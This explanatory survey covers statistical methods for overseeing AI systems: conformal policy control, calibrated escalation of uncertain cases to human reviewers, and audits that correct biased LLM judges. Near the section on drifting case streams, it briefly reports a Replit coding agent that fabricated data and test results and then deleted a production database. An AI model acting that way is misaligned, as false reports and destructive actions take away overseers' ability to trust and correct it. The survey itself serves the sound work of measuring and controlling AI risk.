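This is above the tolerance. The largest β that passes is 0.91, which gives a true risk of 0.185. With 1,000 cases in the same proportions, β is 0.99 and the true risk is 0.198. With 20 cases, β is 0.5 and the true risk is 0.143. The new policy therefore stays closer to the safe one when there are fewer cases.

Real records also vary by chance. If only five of the 100 cases are harmful, β rises to about 1.76 and the true risk to about 0.31. If 15 are harmful, β falls to about 0.36 and the true risk to 0.13. The true risk in this example, averaged over all possible records of 100 cases, is just under 0.2, as the developer wanted. But about four in ten records lead to a policy whose true risk is above 0.2.

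### The theorem

For losses between 0 and B, Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the deployed policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

Here ε is the average relative change in the chosen β when one calibration case replaces another. In the example, swapping a harmless case for a harmful one lowers β from 0.91 to about 0.82, a relative change of about 10%, but most swaps change it far less. If the average change were 3%, the bound would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.224.

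The proof follows conformal risk control up to step 3. It then requires the policy to change smoothly with β, because each possible record leads to a slightly different β. Clipping guarantees this smoothness. Prinster and colleagues show that a 1% increase in β changes the probability of any action by at most about 1%, whatever the two policies are. The developer therefore doesn't have to make an assumption about how smooth the loss is, and that assumption was the weak point in the medical experiment.

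The ε term remains, and the developer doesn't know its value. It should be small when there is plenty of calibration data and the weights are moderate, but it could be large when a few heavily weighted cases determine where the search stops.

### Active learning and sequence design

The active-learning experiments used data on robot-arm movements, airfoil noise and medical spending. Each run began with 48 labelled records, about ten of them for calibration, then added ten more records one at a time. The new policy favoured records on which the model was most uncertain. Prinster and colleagues had marked unusual records as likely to be infeasible, so this policy tended to pick infeasible ones. Conformal policy control kept the violation rate at the target of α = 0.2 on all three datasets while the prediction error fell, in some cases ending lower than without control.

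With only about ten calibration cases, all weighted equally, the imaginary worst case alone would use up 1/11, or about 0.09, out of a total tolerance of 0.2. The method can therefore work from the start of a deployment, but with little room to depart from the safe policy.

The sequence-design experiment is closer to how developers train language models. The task was to write strings of 32 symbols that contain certain hidden patterns, a synthetic stand-in for designing proteins. A string was infeasible if it contained any forbidden pair of neighbouring symbols. The safe policy was a small language model with 14 million parameters, trained on improvements that a genetic algorithm had found. Over 20 rounds, Prinster and colleagues retrained it to prefer higher-scoring strings, using a method known to produce many infeasible ones.

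Without control, infeasible strings soon made up more than 80% of the output. With control, the infeasibility rate followed the chosen tolerance and the scores still improved. Tolerances above 0.6 gave slightly better final results than no control, probably because the system wasted fewer tests on infeasible strings.

A tolerance of 0.6 is reasonable when a failure wastes one test, but far too high for an agent that can delete files. The experiment still supports the claim of risk control at stricter tolerances, but the evidence that safety also improves performance comes from looser ones.

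A fourth experiment searched for the highest point of a two-dimensional function with hidden forbidden regions. With the tolerance set at α = 0.4, the controlled method stayed well below it at three levels of randomness in the search, while the standard method exceeded it. The controlled method earned similar or slightly better rewards. The standard method had no setting that corresponded to a tolerance, so meeting one would have taken further tuning.

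### Where the guarantee can fail

The method needs a starting policy whose risk is already at most α. Prinster and colleagues argue that this requirement is mild, since an earlier deployment or a simple default will do if its risk is acceptable. That is reasonable when α is large, but when α is small, establishing the risk takes a lot of checking. For example, a policy that does harm 1% of the time has a 5% chance of showing no harmful actions in 300 checks. People must also label the loss in every calibration case, so the method reduces human checking only after that work is done.

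Clipping can make the safe policy's rare actions more common, but it can't introduce new ones. If the safe policy never takes an action, β times its probability is zero for every β, so the clipped policy never takes it either. A developer who wants an agent to learn a new kind of action first has to give that action some probability in the safe policy and show that the changed policy is still safe.

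A developer who holds a language model's weights can easily compute the likelihoods, because the model assigns a probability to every piece of text. But the ratios become extreme over long outputs. If a new model makes each token (a word or part of a word) just 1% more probable than the old one, a text of 1,000 tokens becomes about 21,000 times more probable. Clipping whole sessions of a coding agent could then reject nearly everything the new policy proposes. When developers can't compute the likelihoods, Prinster and colleagues suggest estimating them, but they acknowledge that estimation error voids the guarantee.

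Even with known likelihoods, the experiments only approximated the theorem's weights, which are the permutation weights described earlier and sum over every possible order of the data. Prinster and colleagues treated all past cases as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies. For the imaginary case, they used the largest weight found in a sample of proposed actions. A rare action outside the sample could have a larger weight, and the estimated risk would then be too low. The experiments suggest that these approximations work over ten or twenty rounds, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

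The contexts must also stay the same, and so must the consequences of each action. If users respond to a bolder coding agent by giving it harder tasks, no value of β corrects for this change.

Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, show how much such a change can weaken the guarantee in the simpler case where losses never rise with λ. They extend the earlier bound for fixed weights from coverage to any such loss, multiplying its penalty by the range of the loss. If the original penalty is 0.05 and losses run from 0 to 1, a tolerance of 0.1 guarantees only that the expected loss is at most 0.15. Nobody has extended this bound to policy control. Prinster and colleagues recommend recalibrating when contexts shift, which requires a way to detect the shift.

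Finally, the guarantee covers only average risk and, like the one for prediction sets, can hide a high error rate in one uncommon type of case. A developer with an unusually favorable record may also deploy a policy whose risk is well above the tolerance, as in the example with five harmful cases. Seldonian algorithms instead guarantee that the policy they return meets its limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They are more conservative and return a policy only when the evidence is strong enough. They also can't make an unsafe policy trained by someone else safe enough to use, whereas conformal policy control does this by rejecting some of the policy's actions. The high-probability guarantee is closer to what a developer needs for a single deployment with serious consequences, while the average guarantee is easier to defend for a company that runs many separate calibrations and can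 withstand a bad one.

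## Deciding which cases go to a human while the model keeps learning

Conformal policy control reduces risk by rejecting some of a new version's actions. Another way to reduce risk is selective escalation, in which the system acts alone when its confidence is above a threshold and passes every other case to a human. The developer uses calibration data to choose a threshold that keeps errors below a tolerance.

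The tolerance can apply to the error rate among automated cases or to the overall error rate. Suppose a system handles 600 of 1,000 cases alone and gets 30 wrong, and reviewers get the other 400 right. The error rate is 5% among the automated cases and 3% overall. If reviewers make no mistakes, a limit on the automated error rate also limits the overall one. But a system can meet a limit on the overall rate and still get many automated cases wrong, as in the bug-report example.

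A developer could also let the model decide when to ask a human, but models do this poorly. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested the small model Qwen3.5-9B with penalties under which it should act only when at least 75% sure. It chose the option with the lower penalty in 62.0% of cases. Telling it the penalties raised this to 63.9%, and also letting it reason raised it to 78.8%.

### Calibrating the threshold for a fixed model

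Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, study language models that judge which of two answers is better. The right choice is the one most human annotators prefer. Given a tolerance α and a failure probability δ, their method tests thresholds in a fixed order:

1. Start with a very strict threshold and take the calibration cases whose confidence exceeds it.
2. Count how often the model disagrees with the humans. Find the highest true disagreement rate that would give a count this low with probability at least δ.
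3. If that rate is at most α, approve the threshold and try a slightly looser one. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

With α = δ = 0.1 and 100 cases above the threshold, the threshold passes if there are at most five disagreements. If the true disagreement rate were 10%, the probability of seeing five or fewer would be 5.8%, which is below δ, while the probability of seeing six or fewer would be 11.7%, which is above it.

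With probability at least 1 − δ, the model agrees with humans on at least a share 1 − α of the cases it decides at the chosen threshold. This is stronger than a marginal guarantee because it covers the particular threshold the user ends up with. The guarantee holds because the method tests thresholds in a fixed order. To approve any unsafe threshold, it must first approve the earliest unsafe one, which happens with probability at most δ.

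A better confidence score lets the method decide more cases. To compute this score, Jung and colleagues prompt the model five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and average the results. They also arrange the judge models in a sequence, so that a cheap model passes low-confidence cases to a stronger one. Cases where even the strongest model has low confidence stay undecided, and a user can send those to people.

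On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with humans 77.8% of the time when it judged every comparison. With a target of 85% agreement and 500 calibration cases, the sequence of judges decided 63.2% of comparisons and met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits. GPT-4 made 17.5% of those decisions. Choosing GPT-4's threshold by the observed error rate, without the safety margin in step 2, met the target in 54.4% of splits.

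The method did less well when retested with newer judges. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran it on four datasets with two sequences of models. It met an 85% target in 37–91% of splits, when in theory it should do so in about 90%. They point out that confidence doesn't always rise with human agreement, and they trained a small network to rank cases better, which raised the range to 43–95%.

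A poor ranking can't fully explain the shortfall, though, because the argument about the earliest unsafe threshold works for any fixed order. A poor ranking should only make the method stop early and decide fewer cases. Noise in finite test sets could explain part of the shortfall, but a success rate of 37% on random splits of a single dataset suggests that something else went wrong too.

### Why learning from escalated cases breaks the calibration

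Each case sent to a human produces a label that a developer will want to use for training. But these labels give no direct information about errors among the automated cases, and a threshold based on the old model's scores may not suit the retrained model.

Suppose a model handles 600 of 1,000 cases alone and gets 24 wrong, an error rate of 4%. The developer trains it on the reviewed cases and keeps the same confidence threshold. The model becomes more confident, and another 200 cases pass the threshold. It gets 30 of them wrong. The error rate among automated cases is now 54/800, or 6.75%.

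Recalibrating on the labels used for training doesn't solve this. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) used the same 1,000 decisions to adjust a model's confidence scores and to choose its escalation threshold. The error rate was 9.2% on those decisions, within the 10% target, but 14.0% on new ones. Because the adjustment was fitted to those 1,000 decisions, it gave low confidence to the ones that had gone wrong, which made the threshold look safer than it was.

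A developer could use half the labels for training and half for calibration. When labels are scarce, this gives a worse model and a more cautious threshold, both of which send more cases to a human.

### How CARE uses each label twice

*CAREful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes calibrated adaptive rectification and escalation (CARE), a method for yes-or-no decisions that trains and calibrates on the same labels.

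CARE leaves the AI model unchanged and learns a correction to the model's probabilities from the differences between the model's answers and the human ones. The correction is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar cases need similar adjustments. If a driving system misjudges a pedestrian at one junction, the human label also changes the system's predictions at similar junctions. The corrected probability gives both the answer and the confidence in it.

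To calibrate, CARE trains extra copies of the correction, each without one fold (a small group) of the reviewed cases. Each case can then test the copy trained without it and help train the others. The copy's score on that case is 0 if its answer is right, and otherwise its confidence in its wrong answer.

For example, say there are 99 copies with equal weights and the tolerance ε is 10%. When a new case arrives, CARE finds the copies that agree with the proposed answer and takes the lowest confidence among those copies and the main model. The system acts alone only if at least 95 of the 99 copies agree with the answer and have scores below that confidence. The opposite answer would then look unusual compared with nearly all the reviewed cases.

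The requirement is 95 rather than 90 because the comparisons involve different copies and so don't give a single ranking of the hundred cases. We call a case strange if it beats cases with at least 1 − ε/2 of the total weight, and we write u for the combined weight of the strange cases.

- Strange cases win comparisons worth at least u(1 − ε/2).
- Against each other they win at most u²/2, since each comparison has at most one winner.
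- Against all other cases they win at most u(1 − u).

So u(1 − ε/2) ≤ u − u²/2, which gives u ≤ ε. The new case is therefore strange with probability at most ε.

The reviewed cases need unequal weights because the system chose which cases people reviewed. If it reviews each kind of case with a fixed probability, ordinary likelihood-ratio weights apply, and a case with a 20% chance of review should count four times as much as one with an 80% chance. When the system learns, the chance of review also depends on earlier labels. To account for this, CARE swaps a held-out case with the new one in the log, reruns the learning and the review policy on the altered history, and computes how probable the logged review decisions would have been. The held-out case gets more weight if the swap makes those decisions more probable.

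This replay would be circular if the confidence threshold were the only reason for a review, because each old threshold depends on older weights, which depend on still older thresholds. CARE therefore has a separate acquisition rule that selects cases at random, giving every case a probability of review that doesn't depend on the current threshold. Labels obtained this way update the correction immediately. When a case goes to a person only because it failed the threshold, the label settles that case but doesn't enter training until the next checkpoint, when CARE refits everything.

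The theorem assumes that cases are independent draws from one distribution and that reviewers are always right. Then, at any fixed time step, the combined human and AI decision is wrong with probability at most ε, however good or bad the AI model and the correction are. For each step, this guarantee is stronger than that of adaptive conformal inference, but it needs much stronger assumptions about the data.

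The theorem also requires accurate weights. If the weights could be off by γ in total variation, CARE must raise the required share from 1 − ε/2 to 1 − ε/2 + γ. At a 5% tolerance, any γ above 0.025 pushes that share past 100%, so the system can never act alone.

### What CARE achieved on four datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested CARE on predicted collisions in driving scenarios (nuPlan), hate speech (HateBench), videos of workplace hazards (iSafetyBench) and instructions that a robot should or shouldn't carry out (ASIMOV). CARE needed 25–81% fewer human queries than the baselines. The table compares CARE's results at a 5% tolerance with those of a threshold calibrated once on the original AI's confidence. The last column divides CARE's combined error by the share of cases it automated.

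| Dataset | Escalated, fixed threshold | Escalated, CARE | Combined error, CARE | Error among automated cases, CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 50.3% | 26.6% | 4.36% | 5.9% |
| HateBench (Perspective detector) | 54.0% | 21.5% | 3.71% | 4.7% |
| iSafetyBench | 57.1% | 21.7% | 3.79% | 4.8% |
| ASIMOV | 90.5% | 50.8% | 4.76% | 9.7% |

On ASIMOV, the combined error stayed within the tolerance, although nearly one in ten automated decisions was wrong. A robot's owner would probably care more about the error rate among automated decisions.

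CARE's savings depend on which fixed threshold it is compared with. On iSafetyBench, the fixed threshold used the AI's stated confidence, which was unreliable. When confidence was instead computed from the probability the AI gave its answer, the fixed threshold escalated 35.1% of cases and CARE 24.8%. CARE also escalates fewer cases partly because it runs closer to the error limit. On nuPlan, its combined error was 4.36%, compared with 3.20% for the fixed threshold. That explains only part of the difference, because even a looser fixed threshold with an error of 5.73% escalated 35.4% of cases.

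Most of the benefit seems to come from learning. Between the first and last thousand nuPlan cases, the corrected model's error before any human help fell from 13.1% to 8.6%, and the share of cases sent to a human fell from 43.8% to 25.6%.

These experiments used the benchmarks' stored labels in place of human reviewers, except on nuPlan, where a more detailed simulation supplied the answers. They also left out the separate acquisition rule and shortened the replays. With equal weights, the theorem's rule needs at least 39 copies to automate anything at a 5% tolerance, but the experiments used between 5 and 24, so they must have relied on very uneven weights or a looser rule. Average combined error mostly stayed below the tolerance, though it reached 5.31% for one of the eight hate-speech detectors. The results are good evidence for the practical method, but they do little to show that the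 theorem covers it.

### Certifying a rule before deployment

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, keep the system fixed and use the human effort at the start. In their workflow, one model writes an answer and another scores it and gives feedback. The first model revises the answer until the score passes a threshold or the attempts run out. If no answer passes, the task goes to a human expert. A release rule consists of a threshold and a maximum number of attempts.

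Cho and Sun test every rule that combines a threshold with a limit on attempts, because raising the threshold or allowing fewer attempts doesn't always reduce errors. They assign each pilot task a random threshold and run the workflow until an answer passes, and an expert marks that answer right or wrong. The mark counts for every rule with the same threshold that allows at least as many attempts as the answer needed. For each rule, they compute the probability of so few errors if its true error rate were α. A correction for multiple tests keeps the chance of approving any unsafe rule below δ. They deploy the approved rule that seems to automate the most.

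With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate among released answers is at most α. If no rule passes, people handle everything.

The case study used 8,495 questions about financial reports, three thresholds and up to ten attempts, with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. Under these settings, approving the first rule takes at least 88 marked answers, even if none is wrong. With 1,000 marks, the method usually approved nothing, and average automation was 2.50%. With 5,000 marks, average automation rose to 24.17%, and about 1.2% of released answers were wrong. If marking an answer takes an expert as long as doing the task, it takes about 21,000 further tasks to save the time spent on those 5,000 marks. Here too, benchmark grading replaced the experts.

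Simpler rules were less reliable. Releasing an answer after three or five consecutive scores of at least 0.90 or 0.95 automated 77–87% of tasks, but 5.7–8.2% of the released answers were wrong.

The number of marks needed grows as the inverse square of the margin between a rule's error rate and the tolerance. In simulations, a margin of five percentage points required 600 marks and a margin of one point required 16,300. Cho and Sun prove that no method can improve on this growth rate, even one that chooses adaptively which answers experts mark. Running the AI more often doesn't help, because its records show only how often answers pass, not whether they are right.

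### Two kinds of guarantee

CARE's guarantee is marginal, meaning that it limits the average error across deployments. At a 5% tolerance, it would allow one deployment in ten to have a combined error of 40% if the other nine had 1%, since the average is 4.9%. Cho and Sun's guarantee holds with high probability, which suits a single high-stakes deployment better. Their limit applies to the answers that no person checks.

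Their guarantee holds only while the models stay the same. If the company retrains either model, it needs new marks, because the old ones are for answers that the new version might not give. For a system that changes weekly, repeated certification could easily take more expert time than it saves. CARE's guarantee still holds after the correction is retrained, which is why its method is more complex.

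### Wrong and inconsistent human labels

Both methods treat the human answer as correct, although escalation selects the cases where people are least reliable. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgments on each of 600 conversations. On average, 90.2% of annotators chose the majority answer when the AI judges had decided the case, and 81.5% when they hadn't. A single reviewer of the undecided cases would therefore differ from the majority 18.5% of the time. If reviewers made mistakes that often on the 21.7% of iSafetyBench clips that CARE escalated, the combined error would be 7.8% instead of 3.8%. CARE also learns from these labels, so a wrong label can cause errors on similar cases.

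Cho and Sun's guarantee covers only released answers, so reviewers' mistakes on escalated tasks don't affect it, but mistakes in the pilot do. If experts overlook errors there, the true error rate can exceed the certified limit, as it can in adaptive conformal inference. If they instead catch every error but reject 4% of correct answers, a rule with a true error rate of 1.2% appears to have one of 5.2%, and it won't reliably be approved, however many answers they mark. Having several experts mark each answer could reduce both problems but would cost more per answer.

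### A changing stream of cases

CARE accounts for changes caused by its own reviewing and learning, but not for changes in the cases users bring, whether those result from outside events or from improvements in the system. The nuPlan experiments used scenarios in random order, which removes any drift.

Jung and colleagues tested a mild shift, calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others, and met their targets in at least 90.7% of splits. The finance study gives similar, indirect evidence. Its strictest rule, which requires a perfect score within ten attempts, released answers with an error rate of 1.2% on the held-out questions and 1.5% on a separate calibration set of especially hard questions. It released fewer answers to the hard questions, so a shift towards them would mostly have sent more work to people. Looser rules had error rates above 10% on the hard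 questions. A very strict threshold may therefore keep errors low under some drift, but neither theorem guarantees this.

Independence is also doubtful for agents, whose errors can come in clusters. Yan and colleagues describe a Replit coding agent that fabricated data and test results before it deleted a production database in July 2025. A threshold based only on confidence in the current action doesn't account for earlier warning signs like these. Cho and Sun avoid part of this problem because they require independence only between tasks, so attempts within a task can depend on one another. But if each task is a whole agent session, the developer learns about a failure only after the session ends.

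### Uneven error across groups

Neither guarantee applies to groups separately. In one experiment, though, Zhang and colleagues divided the nuPlan scenarios into six groups, and CARE kept the final combined error below the 5% tolerance in each, at 3.0% to 4.5%. It did this by varying the share of cases it escalated, from 10% in the easiest group to 57% in the hardest. The error rate among the cases it automated in the hardest group was still about 7.6%.

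With the fixed threshold, errors exceeded the tolerance in two groups, both consisting of scenarios where the original AI predicted no collision. The AI is wrong in only 6–7% of these scenarios, but its confidence is high, so few of them reach a person. Escalation can't correct errors made with such high confidence. For example, the most confident security error in *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* had a calibrated confidence of 1.0, so no threshold would have sent it to a human. Finding such errors requires random audits of the automated cases in each group.

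## Estimating error rates from a small number of human labels

A developer can estimate how many errors escalation misses by having people label a few of the cases that nobody reviewed. A machine judge, usually a language model that grades another model's work, can score the rest. Its scores make the estimate more precise, provided the developer corrects for the judge's mistakes.

### Random audits

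In the earlier example, a renamed product raised the error rate among 800 automated cases from 4% to 12%. Suppose an auditor picks 40 of the 800 at random and finds five wrong. Each case had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so each audited case represents 20 cases. The estimate is therefore 100 errors, or 12.5%, compared with the true figure of 96, or 12%.

Inverse-probability weighting estimates the total number of errors by counting an error found in case i 1/πᵢ times, where πᵢ is the probability that the auditor picks that case. An error in a case the auditor doesn't pick counts zero times, so on average an error in case i counts πᵢ × 1/πᵢ = 1 time. The estimated total is therefore right on average, even if the auditor is more likely to pick some cases than others.

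The estimate from a single audit can still be far from the true error rate. With 40 labels and a true rate of 12%, the standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88/40), or 5.1 percentage points. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the Wilson interval for small samples of right-or-wrong outcomes. For five errors in 40 labels, the 95% interval runs from 5.5% to 26.1%. This excludes the old rate of 4%, so the developer learns that the error rate has risen, but not by how much. Halving the interval's width would take about 160 labels.

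The randomness comes from the auditor's own draw, so none of this requires the cases to be exchangeable. The estimate is valid for these 800 cases even if feedback influenced every one of them. Applying it to next month's cases, however, requires assuming that they will be similar.

The method fails if some cases have no chance of being audited. Suppose 100 of the 800 cases contain confidential code that reviewers may not open, and 10% of the other 700 are wrong. The total could then be anything from 70 to 170 errors, or 8.8% to 21.3%, and auditing all 700 wouldn't narrow the range. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) proves a similar result for judges whose accuracy nobody has measured on some kinds of task. In its example, such tasks make up 20% of an agent's work, and the data are consistent with any success rate from 44.5% to 64.5%. The true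 rate is 52.5%, but extrapolating from shorter tasks gives 43.1%, which is below the possible range.

A very small audit probability is almost as bad as zero. An error in a case with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 errors, so finding one would double the estimate in the example.

### The bias of machine judges

The cheapest approach is to have a judge mark all 800 cases and report the share it flags as wrong. Suppose it flags 64 cases, of which 56 really are wrong, and misses the other 40 errors. The reported error rate is then 8%, but the true rate is 12%. Judging more cases would make the developer more confident in the wrong rate without correcting it.

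Small details of a judge's set-up can cause much larger biases. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a set of answers fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" among the example verdicts in the judge's prompt. A skew towards "yes" raised measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one video question benchmark and by 15.6 points on another.

A judge can mostly agree with people and still lead to a different conclusion than their marks would. Arawjo had six language models mark 860 student essays on four topics and averaged their marks. On a random sample, the averages had a level of agreement with trained human raters that is conventionally called substantial. A standard test on the models' marks found a significant difference in quality between the topics (p = 0.0002), but the trained raters' marks for the same essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47).

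In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, false findings were most common when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.8 and 0.9 on several standard measures, a level usually called almost perfect. This is probably because a judge that agrees closely with people has little random noise, so even a small consistent bias looks statistically significant.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the labelled cases to measure the judge's average error, then subtract it from the judge's average score:

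estimate = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ⱼ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ).

The first sum covers N cases that the judge has scored. The second covers n cases with both a judge's score f(X) and a human label Y. Scores and labels are 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "right". Suppose the judge flagged three of the five wrong cases in the audit and none of the 35 right ones. Its average error is 3/40 − 5/40, or −5 percentage points. Subtracting this from the judge's rate of 8% gives an estimate of 13%.

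The estimate adds the judge's average score on one group of cases and subtracts its average score on the other. If both groups come from the same distribution, these two terms cancel on average and leave the mean of Y, however biased the judge is. But the developer must choose the labelled cases at random and must not have used their labels to build the judge.

The variance of the estimate is Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N, compared with Var(Y)/n for human labels alone. With the judge's true error rates, Var(Y) is 0.1056 and Var(f − Y) is 0.0584, so the standard error falls from 5.1 to 3.9 percentage points. When N is much larger than n, the judge helps if Var(f − Y) is smaller than Var(Y), which is equivalent to the correlation between f and Y exceeding σ_f/(2σ_Y). A judge that flagged cases by tossing a coin would not meet this condition and would raise the standard error to 9.6 points.

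*PPI++* (2023) guards against bad judges by multiplying the judge's scores by a weight λ in both sums. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026). The developer estimates the best λ from the data. For a useless judge, it is close to zero, so the estimate uses almost only the human labels. In the example, λ is about 0.8, and the standard error falls slightly further, to 3.8 points.

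### How many labels a judge saves

With the best λ, n human labels combined with the judge give about as precise an estimate as n/(1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)) human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between judge and human and N is the total number of cases. In the example ρ² is 0.47, so 40 labels with the judge are as precise as 72 without it. In Arawjo's simulations, the average gain was 1.57 times at ρ² = 0.4 and about 2.3 times at 0.6. At 0.2 the gain was as low as 1.06 times in the worst setting, and Arawjo advises against using a judge with ρ² below 0.2.

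*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge no more accurate than the model it assesses can at best halve the number of human labels needed, which corresponds to ρ² = 0.5 in the formula. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller. Developers would most like to save labels when testing their strongest model, but they usually have no better model to act as judge, so they should expect to save less than half.

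A weak judge can even make the estimate slightly worse. The guarantee in *PPI++* that its intervals always improve on those from human labels alone holds only with enough labels, because estimating λ adds noise. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that for normally distributed data with n human labels, the correlation must be at least 1/√(n − 2) for the judge to help, which is 0.16 for 40 labels and 0.28 for 15. Judges near those levels would save almost no labels anyway, so this problem matters little in practice.

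### Letting the model choose the next labels

Uniform audits spend most of their labels on cases that the model or judge already gets right. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) use a model both to predict every label and to decide which cases people should label. Case i gets a label with probability πᵢ, and its contribution to the average is

f(Xᵢ) + (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)) × ξᵢ/πᵢ,

where ξᵢ is 1 if a person labels the case and 0 if not. With equal probabilities, this is the prediction-powered estimate again. The variance is lowest when πᵢ is proportional to the typical size of the model's error on cases like i. Since the model may be wrong about where it errs, Zrnic and Candès mix this rule with uniform sampling, which keeps every probability above zero.

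In the sequential version, the model retrains on the labels collected so far and then chooses the next ones. That is feedback, because earlier labels determine which cases get labels later. The estimate survives because of the order in which things happen:

1. Before case t arrives, the developer fixes the model and the selection rule, using only earlier data.
2. The case arrives, and the software records its prediction and its selection probability πₜ.
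3. A random draw decides whether a person labels it.

Given everything that happened before the draw, ξₜ/πₜ is 1 on average. The average contribution is therefore f + (Y − f) = Y, regardless of how the model made its prediction. A bad model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. The developer needs only the probability the software used, whereas computing the permutation weights for conformal prediction also requires the probabilities under reordered histories. The argument fails if nobody recorded πₜ or if a reviewer swaps a tedious case for an easier one.

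Zrnic and Candès tested the fixed version on a survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election, estimating how many people approved of each candidate's messaging. For the same interval width, it needed over 85% fewer labels for Joe Biden and over 70% fewer for Donald Trump than a method using only human labels, and its coverage met the 90% target. Most of this reduction came from the model's predictions. Choosing which cases to label reduced the number of labels by about 25% compared with using the same model and labelling cases at random.

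Letting the model choose which answers to label can also do worse than labelling at random, as happened when it had trained on only ten answers. With retraining after every 100 new answers, this method needed about 30–35% fewer labels than random labelling.

The gain from choosing which items to label depends on how unevenly the errors are spread. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) identifies two other factors, the cheap rater's overall error and the variance of the expensive rater's scores. In a census analysis of age and income, where some predictions can be wrong by far more than others, Zrnic and Candès saved over 60% compared with random labelling. There is less to gain when verdicts are only right or wrong. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, the variance of uniform audits was only 7.7% above that of the ideal rule.

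In the example of 800 cases, the ideal rule would audit four or five of the 64 flagged cases, compared with about three in a uniform audit, and the standard error would stay at about 3.8 points. Using half the audits on flagged cases would raise it to about 4.8, because the hidden errors are among the unflagged cases and each one found there would then count about 37 times.

### Comparing models and agents

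Prediction-powered inference needs fresh labels for every system tested. A method that needs fewer labels is to measure once how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it rejects wrong ones, then use those two rates to correct its scores for every system. The correction divides by J, the sum of the two rates minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. When J is small, the division magnifies the error caused by any change in the judge's accuracy from one system to the next.

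*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares the language models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on test questions with known answers. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| | True difference | Raw judge | Reused error rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |

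In both subjects, the raw scores and the reused rates ranked the wrong model higher, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. PPI++ did well in mathematics. In biology it ranked the models correctly, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 did not contain the true difference. The judge's J for Gemma's biology answers was only 0.09, so PPI++ relied almost entirely on the human labels, and the labelled questions may have favoured Gemma by chance.

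Reusing a judge's error rates is riskier for agents because their records vary greatly in length. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis in which three judges of web agents recognised 84–88% of successful runs among the shortest third of records, but only 18–48% among the longest. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, reusing a judge's average error rates biased the estimated success rates by up to 24.5 percentage points. The 95% intervals contained the true success rate 1.6% of the time, and none of 250 repetitions ranked the agents correctly. With random audits, the bias stayed below 0.3 points, and the intervals contained the true rate 93.9% of the time with uniform sampling and 95.0% when the audits favoured uncertain cases. In a separate simulation, auditing 12% of the runs gave an average error of about two percentage points.

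Correction also gave good coverage or few false findings in two studies with real judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimated how often one model's answers beat another's. When the judge's bias was substantial, intervals from raw scores never contained the true value, while those from PPI++ and similar methods kept their nominal 90% coverage. Arawjo repeated the essay analysis 300 times, each time choosing at random which 30 essays per topic got human labels. The corrected test found a difference between topics in 5.0% of the repeats, which matches the false-positive rate expected at the 5% significance level.

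### Intervals that are too narrow

The correction can fail when there are few labels. The judge in the 800-case example is wrong on 6% of cases, so an audit of 40 has an 8% chance (0.94⁴⁰) of finding no disagreement. If that happens, the estimate stays at 8%, and the usual formula gives an interval of 6.1% to 9.9%, which excludes the true rate of 12%.

When the judge agrees with every human label, Arawjo suggests adding two invented cases to the labelled set, one where the judge wrongly flags a good answer and one where it misses an error. The interval then runs from 1.1% to 14.9%, which includes the true value. Arawjo's software reports no corrected statistics for a system or condition with fewer than 15 human labels, and the recommended minimum is 30.

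The problem is more severe when the predictor is trained on the same labels that correct it. In simulations from *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), intervals meant to cover the truth 95% of the time did so about 58% of the time when people had labelled 10% of the cases, and 84% when they had labelled 20%. Cross-fitting, which holds labels out in turn as CARE does, brought coverage close to 95% once people had labelled 20% of the cases.

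Another option is to assume bounds on the judge's error rates, as in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). This makes estimates less variable when labels are scarce but introduces a small bias. It may suit a rough comparison between versions, but it is harder to justify for a safety limit because the interval is valid only if the assumed bounds are right.

### When the human labels are wrong

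Reviewers' mistakes distort these estimates, as they do long-run error control. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of real errors and wrongly reject 4% of good answers. If the true error rate is 12%, the measured rate is 0.12 × 0.8 + 0.88 × 0.04 = 13.1%, which is close because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. If the true rate falls to 3%, the measured rate is 6.3%, more than twice the true rate.

A developer who knows both rates can correct the measured error rate by subtracting 0.04 and dividing by 0.76. This correction makes the standard error about a third larger, before counting any uncertainty in the two rates. The developer can estimate those rates by planting errors or by having some cases reviewed a second time, more slowly.

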